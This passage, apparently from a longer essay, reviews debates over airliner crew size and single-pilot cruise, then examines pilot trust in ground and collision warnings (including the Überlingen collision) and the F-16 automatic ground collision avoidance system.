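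Both sides cited accident figures. The task force thought people had drawn unjustified conclusions from Boeing's data, and it found that ALPA had included in the two-person group propeller aircraft, which had a worse record. McLucas and colleagues therefore did their own count, covering 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Two-person crews had 2.86 accidents per million departures and three-person crews had 6.28, but turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of the gap. For accidents in which investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor, the rates were 1.46 for two-person crews and 1.73 for three-person crews. Per million flight hours, two-person crews had the higher rate of these accidents, at 1.58 compared with 0.96.

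The unions' best evidence came from confidential reports that pilots had sent to NASA. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews saw a conflicting aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person saw it first in 37 per cent of cases. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified. In a separate FAA database, three-person crews reported more near misses per departure, though a larger crew may simply notice more of them.

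The task force unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Its judgment that two-person crews were "at least as safe" was a little stronger than its evidence supported, because only 74 of the accidents were crew-related, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

McLucas and colleagues did not attribute either side's position to self-interest, because they thought pilots had no reason to bankrupt the airlines that employed them and airlines had no reason to cause crashes. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not. This difference seems to reflect trust in a familiar arrangement more than a reading of the evidence, although pilots in three-person crews also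 had more jobs to lose.

Almost every airliner designed since then has had a two-pilot cockpit, and fatal accidents per flight have fallen to a small fraction of their 1981 rate. Better engines, training and collision warnings all helped, so flight engineers may still have made some contribution to safety. But flying became much safer without them, which makes it hard to argue that airlines needed to keep them. ALPA itself had conceded in 1981 that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary.

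### The French strikes

In France the argument continued over the A320, which Air France and the domestic airline Air Inter planned to fly with two pilots. Flight crews went on strike in the late 1980s to keep a third person in the cockpit, but the airlines flew the A320 with two. European pilots' groups and ALPA had already argued for a third crew member in a 1980 pamphlet, where they based their case on workload and advised caution with accident statistics.

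The accident that best fits the French unions' case happened on 20 January 1992, when an Air Inter A320 descended into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. A third person might have noticed, though flight engineers did not always prevent this kind of lapse. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 with a flight engineer on board ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear problem.

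### From two pilots to one

Airlines cannot currently fly large passenger aircraft with one pilot. *Single-pilot airline operations* cites British law, which requires at least two pilots on public transport aircraft above 5,700 kg. Manufacturers have proposed relaxing the European rules for the cruise. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly the cruise while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. A more radical proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

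Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of one-pilot cruise on large aircraft, according to Travel Tomorrow. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* describes Project Connect, in which Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to introduce one-pilot cruise on long-haul flights by 2025.

Manufacturers start their case for smaller crews by pointing out that little happens in a normal cruise. The autopilot flies, and European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other keeps watch. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest. If one pilot could safely fly the cruise alone, two might be enough for some of those flights. Airbus also says pilots could organise their rest better. AviTrader names the Airbus A350, and potentially the Boeing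 787 and 777X, as suitable because they exceed the minimum certification standards. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report that says the motive for smaller crews is often economic, either to save on pilots' pay or to cope with a pilot shortage.

Union leaders call single-pilot flying "a profit-driven scheme" in a statement quoted in Flying's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say*. In ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), the union calls two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature on every airline flight. Losing the second pilot is different from losing the flight engineer, because after the engineer left, either pilot could still take over from the other at once, which isn't possible while one of them is asleep. The union's objection therefore has a basis, even if a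 sceptic might conclude from its 1981 argument that two pilots were not enough that it defends whatever crew its members currently have.

### What one pilot would have to do alone

EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether cruising with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as cruising with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on literature reviews, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The simulated shifts lasted 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake and brief the resting pilot.

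Manufacturers assume that equipment can detect a pilot's collapse, wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft stable in the meantime. Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. Rutten and colleagues put its probability among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, though they don't specify whether that is per flight or per hour. Unions assume that a colleague notices much more than a collapse. In a 1971 simulation, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. They can see someone sweating or pressing the wrong buttons, and can ask what is the matter. The researchers found no equipment that did this as well, and they expected pilots to reject intrusive sensors. Even an emergency system that can land the aircraft helps only after the pilot's incapacitation has been detected.

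Cabin crew could check on the pilot at the controls every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights may carry no cabin crew. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, which is less than the length of a shift, and a pilot who has to leave the controls is effectively incapacitated. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake, understand what has happened and put on an oxygen mask.

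When everything went normally, pilots alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower and complained of boredom. But a complex failure in the A350 simulator could produce a high workload, though this varied widely between crews. ALPA argues that safety declines as workload rises, especially when something has gone wrong. The manufacturers would have the lone pilot wake the other one. In a simulated medical emergency, pilots who did this early had less to do than those who waited.

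How well this works depends on how soon the woken pilot can help. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes, according to Rutten and colleagues. One encouraging result for the manufacturers is that crews in the A320 simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken, even though that pilot had been up for less than three minutes. But few crews took part, and they reported difficulty working as a team again. A rule could keep the woken pilot away from the controls for a fixed period, but pilots doubted that a captain would obey it in an emergency.

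The two sides also disagree about fatigue. One-pilot cruise would give each pilot more chances to sleep but would also leave each one alone for longer. In the simulator, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot shift, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether crews would be better rested overall.

The unions' clearest support came from evidence on cross-checking. Airlines rely on each pilot to catch the other's mistakes, and aircraft systems can do only part of this. In a simulator, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for a medical diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. The researchers found no technology or procedure that would fully replace this check.

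During one-pilot cruise, a hijacker or violent passenger might stop the resting pilot from getting back to the cockpit. The pilot at the controls could also lock the other out, as a Germanwings first officer did in March 2015 before flying an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Pilots already leave each other alone for toilet breaks, but one-pilot cruise would extend that time from minutes to hours.

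### The European verdict and what followed

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for one-pilot cruise. Their conclusion was about what could be proved, and the burden of proof was on those proposing the change. Manufacturers had withheld details of several systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. In a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the unions' concerns "now supported by science". The study does support the concerns about incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia, but it did not measure how many more accidents one-pilot cruise would cause. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) examined single-pilot flights less closely in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

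The researchers also expected little economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and would save money only if regulators let two-pilot crews work longer days. The unions' complaint about profit therefore makes most sense if they expected the airlines to ask for longer days next.

EASA had already delayed its decision on reduced crews. It opened a rulemaking task on one-pilot cruise in December 2023, but in January 2025 it moved its target from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that, after the research ended, the agency said it needed further studies and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* explains that EASA made reduced crews part of its work on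 a "smart cockpit". Before reconsidering them, EASA wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) is about reducing crews. But the agency is moving towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in aviation, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), which reports on cockpit systems demonstrated in Cologne that September. Manufacturers can therefore develop much of the technology they would need for one-pilot cruise and introduce it first as help for two pilots.

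The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that on 28 September the US FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Citation business jets certified for two. When flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. The FAA had also found poor training and falsified records among the exemption schemes. The comparison covers only single-pilot flights, so it does not show how much a second pilot would have helped. It does suggest that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two pilots, as present airliners are.

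### Asking the pilots

*Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) examines how far trust in automation and worries about jobs explain pilots' opposition. It analyses 125 responses to an anonymous online questionnaire from current, former and trainee commercial pilots (107 men and 18 women). Respondents rated their willingness to fly with reduced crews on a five-point scale and answered questions about trust in automation and job insecurity.

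Average acceptance was 1.85 out of 5, and 101 of the 125 respondents rejected reduced crews. One-pilot cruise scored 2.12 and single-pilot flying 1.59. In written answers, they worried most about emergencies and the loss of a second person to check their work. Many welcomed automation as an aid but not as a replacement for a colleague. Some would consider one-pilot cruise if they had highly reliable automation whose behaviour they could understand, good ground support and clear procedures.

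Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews, but the correlation was moderate (0.32) and left most of the variation unexplained. Older respondents were somewhat less willing. Job insecurity had almost no correlation with acceptance (−0.07), and Kranich and colleagues concluded that pilots' views depend mainly on safety rather than their careers.

The data support that conclusion only weakly. With 125 respondents, a correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.10, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of job worries. The researchers also had to drop one of the job-insecurity questions to reach an acceptable level of consistency. Nearly everyone rejected reduced crews, which left little variation for any motive to explain. Although "perceived safety" is in the paper's title, the researchers report no scale for it,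 so they could not compare its influence with that of job worries.

The sample may also be skewed, because pilots who feel strongly about losing a colleague are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The paper does not report how many people saw the invitation. The survey therefore cannot establish that 81 per cent of airline pilots oppose reduced crews. A significance test doesn't fix this, because it accounts only for chance. The preference for one-pilot cruise over single-pilot flying is more dependable, since the same people rated both.

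An anonymous questionnaire may encourage frankness, but respondents can still misjudge their own motives, and their answers don't show whether they would refuse to fly. The conditions they attached to one-pilot cruise offer a better test of their motives. If manufacturers meet those conditions and show that the result is as safe as flying with two pilots, continued opposition would be much harder to explain as a safety judgement. Manufacturers have not yet done so, and until they do, pilots have good reason to object on safety grounds, whether or not they also fear for their jobs.

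## Ground and traffic warnings, where the pilot has the last word

In 1981, American pilots argued for a third crew member, partly to look out for other aircraft. Airlines have since given much of that work to collision warning systems, and they already had another device to warn crews about high ground. The standard versions of these systems don't move the controls, so the pilot has to decide whether to believe the alarm, sometimes within a few seconds.

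### Warnings from radio height

Airlines began installing the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) in the early 1970s. The FAA required it on large American airliners after a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board.

The system depended mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures only the height above the ground directly below. A computer tracked how quickly the height was shrinking and worked out how long the aircraft had left:

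time to impact = height above the ground ÷ rate at which that height is shrinking

Suppose an airliner is flying level at 250 knots, or about 420 feet per second, 1,000 feet above the ground. If the ground starts to rise by one foot in every ten, the aircraft's height above it falls by 42 feet per second, and the aircraft hits the ground in about 24 seconds. If the ground rises by one foot in every two, the aircraft hits it in less than five seconds. The radio altimeter cannot detect a cliff until the aircraft is over it.

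The same limitation produced false alarms. An aircraft crossing a ridge with plenty of room also has ground rising quickly beneath it, and the computer could not detect that the ridge was about to end. Crews who regularly flew into airports among hills heard warnings on safe approaches. Engineers could make the system less sensitive, but then it would warn even later of a real mountain.

In November 1983 an Avianca Boeing 747 was descending towards Madrid at night, too low and off course, when its ground proximity warning system (GPWS) sounded a "pull up" warning. The captain answered "bueno, bueno" ("all right, all right") and kept descending. The aircraft hit a series of hills, killing 181 of the 192 people on board. Spanish investigators listed the crew's failure to act on the warning among the contributing factors.

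Even so, the equipment seems to have saved many lives. By one widely quoted count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal crashes of this kind a year before GPWS and about two a year by the mid-1970s. American controllers also got a low-altitude alarm on their radar in the 1970s, so GPWS may not account for all of the improvement that followed.

### Adding a map

Some crews obeyed GPWS warnings and still crashed. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 strayed off course in the dark near Cali, Colombia. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact, and the pilots pulled up at once but left the speed brakes extended. The crash killed 159 people.

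From 1996, manufacturers offered a version that stores a map of the world's terrain. The computer finds the aircraft's position, usually by satellite, and compares its projected path with the map. It can give a caution about a minute before a collision and an order to pull up about half a minute before. It can also distinguish a ridge from the foot of a mountain and stores the locations of runways, which removes many of the false alarms. A coloured display shows the crew the high ground, so they can see why the alarm has sounded. In Lee and See's terms, this gives pilots reason to trust the system's process as well as its performance.

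However, a map can be out of date or incomplete, which gives pilots a new reason to disbelieve the warning. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet 100, a Russian airliner, was on a demonstration flight from Jakarta, flying in cloud near Mount Salak. The captain, an experienced test pilot, had been talking to a potential customer in the cockpit. According to Indonesia's transport safety investigators, the terrain system issued a pull-up warning 38 seconds before impact, then repeated "avoid terrain" six times. The captain assumed that the database was wrong and switched the warning off. All 45 people on board died. Simulations showed that the crew could have avoided the crash if they had responded within 24 seconds of the first warning.

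The captain's guess was plausible, because databases do contain errors. But he was in cloud and could not see the ground, and he had time to climb first and check the database afterwards.

### How a good device trains pilots to ignore it

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, would be poor for a terrain warning. Suppose that designers do ten times better. One approach in 10,000 is truly hazardous, the system warns on 99 per cent of those, and it warns wrongly on only 0.1 per cent of safe approaches. Over a million approaches:

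- 100 are hazardous, and the system warns on 99 of them.
- 999,900 are safe, and the system warns on about 1,000 of them.
- Of roughly 1,099 warnings, 99 are real, which is 9 per cent.

For half the warnings to be real, false alarms would have to be about as rare as the danger itself, which means the system could warn wrongly on only about one safe approach in 10,000. This becomes harder to achieve as other improvements make flying safer.

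On these figures, a pilot who flies 9,000 approaches in a career will hear about ten warnings, nine of them false. The chance that the first five are all false is 62 per cent. Most pilots would therefore learn from experience to expect false warnings, although the device misses only one hazard in a hundred.

Ignoring the warning would still be a mistake. A pilot in cloud who obeys a false alarm loses the airline some fuel and a few minutes, while one who ignores a warning takes a one-in-eleven chance of flying into the ground. But each time he ignores a false alarm, he lands safely and on time, which encourages him to ignore the next warning. In clear daylight he may have better evidence than the machine, because he can see the ridge and judge that he will clear it. The danger is that he gets used to discounting warnings in clear weather and then does the same in cloud.

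### Opposite instructions for two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft. It sends out radio queries about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The computer calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay in its reply, then divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft meet.

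TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic", which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready to act. If the aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would pass. When both aircraft have TCAS, the computers coordinate by data link. If one selects a climb, it sends a message that rules out a climb for the other, which then has to select a descent.

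*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) describes how designers expect a pilot to respond to a TCAS instruction to climb or descend. The pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds, at a quarter of a g. From level flight, the aircraft takes about another three seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. Thirty seconds after the instruction, it has moved nearly 590 feet up or down.

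If two aircraft start at the same height and both crews obey TCAS, they end up almost 1,200 feet apart. If one crew obeys and the other does nothing, they end up nearly 590 feet apart. But if one crew descends as instructed and the other, told to climb, descends at the same rate, they gain no separation. Doing the opposite of an instruction is therefore worse than ignoring it, because it cancels out the other crew's correct response.

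### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

This happened over southern Germany shortly before midnight local time. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, reconstructs it from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and data stored in both TCAS units.

A Tupolev Tu-154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, controlled from Zurich. One controller was working there while his colleague rested, a practice the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years.

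The Tupolev crew had noticed the other aircraft on their display more than two minutes before impact and were trying to locate it. Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS sounded "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. The 757's co-pilot had just left his seat for the lavatory. Seven seconds after the alert, the controller, who had only just seen the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet.

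The Tupolev's instructor, who was in command, told the pilot flying to descend. With 36 seconds left, the pilot pushed the control column forward, and at that moment TCAS issued a command to climb. The 757's TCAS issued a command to descend, and its captain complied about two seconds later.

Three seconds after the Tupolev's TCAS instruction, a co-pilot who was sitting behind the others and had no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the co-pilot asked. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his order and added that the traffic was to the right, at two o'clock, when it was actually on the left. The flight navigator said the other aircraft would pass beneath them, but the pilot pushed the column forward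 again.

Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the 757's crew received a TCAS command to descend faster and complied. Nine seconds later, they reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS command to increase their climb, and the co-pilot again called out the command. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

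The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his order and continued to descend against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the rules on TCAS, from the international aviation body down to the manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had attended TCAS training, but none had practised realistic whole flights in a simulator.

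The crew showed little sign of distrusting the machine. They had been using the TCAS display to look for the other aircraft, and one of them argued for obeying TCAS. But its instruction conflicted with the controller's, which had come first, and they had good reason to think the controller could see both aircraft. The instructor chose wrongly, but the rules should already have specified which instruction to follow.

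The rules are now much clearer. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss regulator FOCA, requires pilots to obey an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control. American crews may decline if they think obeying would be dangerous, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it. Engineers also revised TCAS, which never reversed its instructions at Überlingen, to reverse them sooner when one aircraft is manoeuvring against them.

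### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow many of these instructions, and people outside aviation rarely hear about it. Scripps News' *FAA investigating close call between flight school plane, JetBlue passenger jet* (2026) describes a JetBlue crew near Fort Lauderdale who climbed away from a training aircraft after a TCAS alert.

It is hard to say how many traffic warnings pilots follow. According to Fortune (2015), an earlier study of more than 800 flights by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, found that about a quarter of pilots failed to take the correct action. For follow-up alarms, the figure was 36 per cent. When EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, the pilots' answers suggested that they had not followed 15 per cent of instructions and had done the opposite in 6 per cent.

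Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL made the newest detailed measurements, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, where aircraft transmit their TCAS instructions to the ground. By a strict test eight seconds after each instruction, pilots had followed 38 per cent of the instructions, responded too weakly to 24 per cent and moved the wrong way in 34 per cent. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, quoted the 38 and 34 per cent figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* and called the trend alarming.

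The 34 per cent figure largely results from how the test works. About two-thirds of the instructions told pilots who were already climbing or descending to level off, and the "opposite" cases typically began at vertical speeds above 2,100 feet per minute. A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then levels off at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the end of the eight seconds, so the strict test counts him as having disobeyed.

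Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second test, which allows for reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its path:

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict test | Test allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The second test is fairer, and IATA planned to add it to the data it gives airlines in 2025. Under this test the Überlingen error almost disappears, but pilots still followed only 29 per cent of instructions to climb and 34 per cent of those to descend. Among aircraft flying level, 24 of the 38 crews told to climb or descend made no measurable response within eight seconds. The sample is small and the radar updated only every four seconds, but a crew cruising level probably has the least reason to expect the instruction.

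Compliance also appeared to keep aircraft farther apart, though the sample was small. In the four close encounters where pilots followed an instruction to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically. In the two where pilots did the opposite, the average was 60 feet.

Radar data cannot show why a pilot did not follow an instruction. In the EUROCONTROL survey, the main reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft, which explained 45 per cent of the instructions they had not followed. That may be sound judgement, although a pilot can watch the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height at night. The explanation also fits poorly with the radar data, in which pilots often failed to follow instructions at high altitude too, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot.

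Some pilots misunderstood the instructions. The journalist David Learmount describes an Airbus A319 pilot who heard "adjust vertical speed" while climbing and climbed much faster instead of slowing the climb. Manufacturers later changed the wording to "level off". Training was also patchy. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practised the more demanding instructions, which send an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots who had not followed an instruction reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

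Pilots can switch off TCAS's instructions while keeping its traffic alerts, and deliberate refusal would be easier to detect if they did. Michalski and Drozdowski found this setting on 0.6 per cent of 122,068 airline flights, and believed that most of those crews had selected it by mistake. Very little of the evidence suggests that pilots distrust TCAS itself.

### More automation, or more time

Airbus addressed slow responses by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. On the A380 and A350, the aircraft can enter the required climb or descent without pilot action. A press report reposted by 50skyshades says that Airbus did this partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. If the pilot is flying by hand, the display shows him what to do. Airbus also offers a function that prevents many TCAS instructions by slowing the climb or descent earlier as the aircraft approaches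 its assigned height. This makes TCAS less likely to predict a collision with traffic 1,000 feet beyond that height.

The pilot can still overrule the A350's autopilot by disconnecting it. But if he is startled and freezes, the autopilot follows the TCAS instruction for him, whereas on an older aircraft nothing would happen until he acted. This might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen, because the Tupolev's crew disconnected the autopilot's pitch control to follow the controller just as TCAS told them to climb.

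In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots into simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth and urged them to use their best judgement. The pilots fully complied with TCAS instructions in 68 per cent of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an instruction lasted. Training improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic responses increased the number of runs with full compliance but did much worse on instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

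Pilots have also asked for more warning equipment. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. They were too low for TCAS to give climb or descend instructions. The pilots' union ALPA, which opposes smaller crews, wants airliners to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and can display them in the cockpit. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* quotes the union's president, who cited an NTSB finding that with ADS-B In the jet's crew would have had about a minute to identify the helicopter instead of 19 seconds. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported in September that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations inadequate, including the one on this equipment.

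### The Black Hawk of 2015

*How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, a presentation by American military researchers (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), briefly describes a 2015 night flight over the Gulf coast of Florida by an army UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter carrying four Louisiana guardsmen and seven marines. There was fog, and the cloud was lower and the visibility worse than the crew's briefing had suggested. The pilots became disoriented shortly after take-off and never regained an accurate sense of where they were. They set up the automatic hover, which can hold the helicopter over one spot without any view of the ground, but engaged it far too late, and all 11 people on board died.

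Brill and colleagues present the accident as a case in which distrust of automation killed people, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the crew had help available and did not use it in time. They quote nothing from either pilot about the automatic hover, and a crew who distrusted it completely would have had little reason to set it up. Disorientation is another possible explanation. Pilots who don't realise that they have lost control have no reason to hand over, and once they do realise, they may have only seconds left to find the right switch.

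A warning would have had the same weakness as the automatic hover, since both depend on the pilot to act. Better maps and fewer false alarms might have persuaded the Superjet captain, who heard his alarm clearly and switched it off, but they can't help a pilot who is unconscious or too disoriented to respond. American fighters carried several ground-warning systems, but Niedober and colleagues report that pilots kept flying the aircraft into the ground at the same rate.

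## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system: how it works and why it took thirty years

The US Air Force fitted its F-16s with six kinds of warning before it gave them a system that could pull them away from the ground. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

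Controlled flight into terrain destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people in roughly the fighter's first three decades of service, according to Mayer's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System* reports that the Air Force attributes 26 per cent of its F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes. The research laboratory attributes another 24 per cent of losses to midair collisions. The figure of 48 per cent sometimes given for ground collisions alone is close to the combined total and may include midair collisions.

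The warnings may have saved some F-16 pilots, but they plainly failed to save many others. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Life or Death 250 Milliseconds* argues that they reduced losses, citing the Navy's F/A-18. They could also have helped even though the accident rate stayed flat, if flying became more dangerous over the same years. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) blamed the crashes on an increase in low-level flying and pilots' heavier workload.

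### A safety device for test crews

Engineers began work on an automatic alternative in 1984, using the AFTI/F-16, a modified fighter that the Air Force and NASA used to test new technology. The first version measured the aircraft's height above the ground with a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. Like the early airliner warnings, it could not detect a mountain ahead. Niedober and colleagues reconstructed the history from published sources and from surveys and interviews with the engineers.

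Until 1997 the programme used the system to protect crews testing other things, and never made it a main subject of research. Between 1990 and 1992 the engineers added a digital terrain map. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the system already worked in the 1980s, but data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft to use it.

The system's most persistent advocate was Mark Skoog, an engineer who had investigated crash sites in the 1980s and believed that pilots were dying needlessly. Service to America Medals' *Mark Skoog* describes how he compressed NASA's measurements of the Earth's surface to fit in a memory module small enough for a fighter. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) reports that the system saved its own test aircraft in 1995. The Air Force's money for further development ran out the following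 year.

Skoog found a new sponsor in Sweden, whose air force routinely flew at 100 feet over mountains and was crashing into the ground at about twice the American rate. The Swedish defence procurement agency and Saab, the maker of Sweden's Gripen fighter, joined the work, and Sweden shared the cost. In 1997 the joint team flew tests to find out how early the system could take control without pilots objecting. In 1998 it tested a version that worked across the full range of speeds, heights and attitudes in which the F-16 can fly.

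### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeats one calculation throughout the flight. The best description of the 1998 version is Aviation Week's *Automatic GCAS*, by a journalist who flew in the back seat of the test aircraft. The website F-16.net reprints it as *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. Together with Skoog's account, it gives these steps:

1. **Locate the aircraft on the map.** The computer combines satellite positioning with inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. The 1998 version also used a radar altimeter to compare the ground passing below with the contours on the map.
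2. **Predict a recovery.** A mathematical model of the F-16 calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the system took over now. The model allows for speed, bank, remaining fuel, the weight and drag of weapons, and the delay before the computers respond.
3. **Compare the recovery with the terrain.** The computer scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach, divides it into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each. This turns the landscape into a single outline. The computer then checks whether the predicted path, with an allowance for errors, would touch it.
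4. **Roll and pull.** If the path is about to touch the outline, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
5. **Hand back control.** Once the aircraft is heading above the terrain, the autopilot disengages. In 1998 a voice announced, "You got it!"

The computer keeps only the highest point in each band, so it treats a single peak as a wall across the whole scan. This simplification is safe if the scan is narrow, but a scan that is too wide would include hills the aircraft was never going to hit and cause needless takeovers. The computer therefore changes the shape of the scan as the aircraft manoeuvres.

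The recovery is violent. The 1998 version rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees per second and increased the pull by about 4 g per second. If the aircraft was upside down and nose-low, the system first pushed the nose towards the sky at negative 1 g, which threw the crew against their straps. During one recovery that the test pilot triggered himself, a spare data cartridge broke out of its compartment and hit the canopy.

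Skoog saw "no reason to be delicate about the roll". A gentle recovery needs more height than a violent one, so the system would have to start it earlier, while an alert pilot still thought he had plenty of room. The manoeuvre was also familiar, because pilots learn to avoid hitting the ground by levelling the wings and pulling up hard. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that this familiarity helped test pilots trust the system.

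### How late a takeover has to be

*Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) describes nuisance warnings as the main limitation of existing systems. To avoid them, the engineers needed to know when a pilot would have pulled up anyway. They asked pilots to fly at the ground in different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each pilot then rated how anxious he had been when he began to pull, which helped the engineers identify runs on which he had pulled earlier or later than he intended.

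Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Skoog and his colleagues instead measured the time left before the last moment at which a hard pull would still just clear the ground. They found that an automatic recovery could begin up to 1.5 seconds before that moment without pilots considering it a nuisance. The same limit could apply to any aircraft, because the calculation of that moment already includes how quickly the aircraft can manoeuvre.

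Test pilots were a suitable group for this purpose, even though they may tolerate more risk than most. A takeover is a nuisance only if it comes before the pilot would have acted, so a cautious pilot who pulls up early will never experience one. If the takeover comes late enough for the boldest pilots, it should be late enough for the others. The journalist, watching a mountain approach from the back seat, wanted to pull up well before the test pilot did.

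### An illustration: a 30-degree dive

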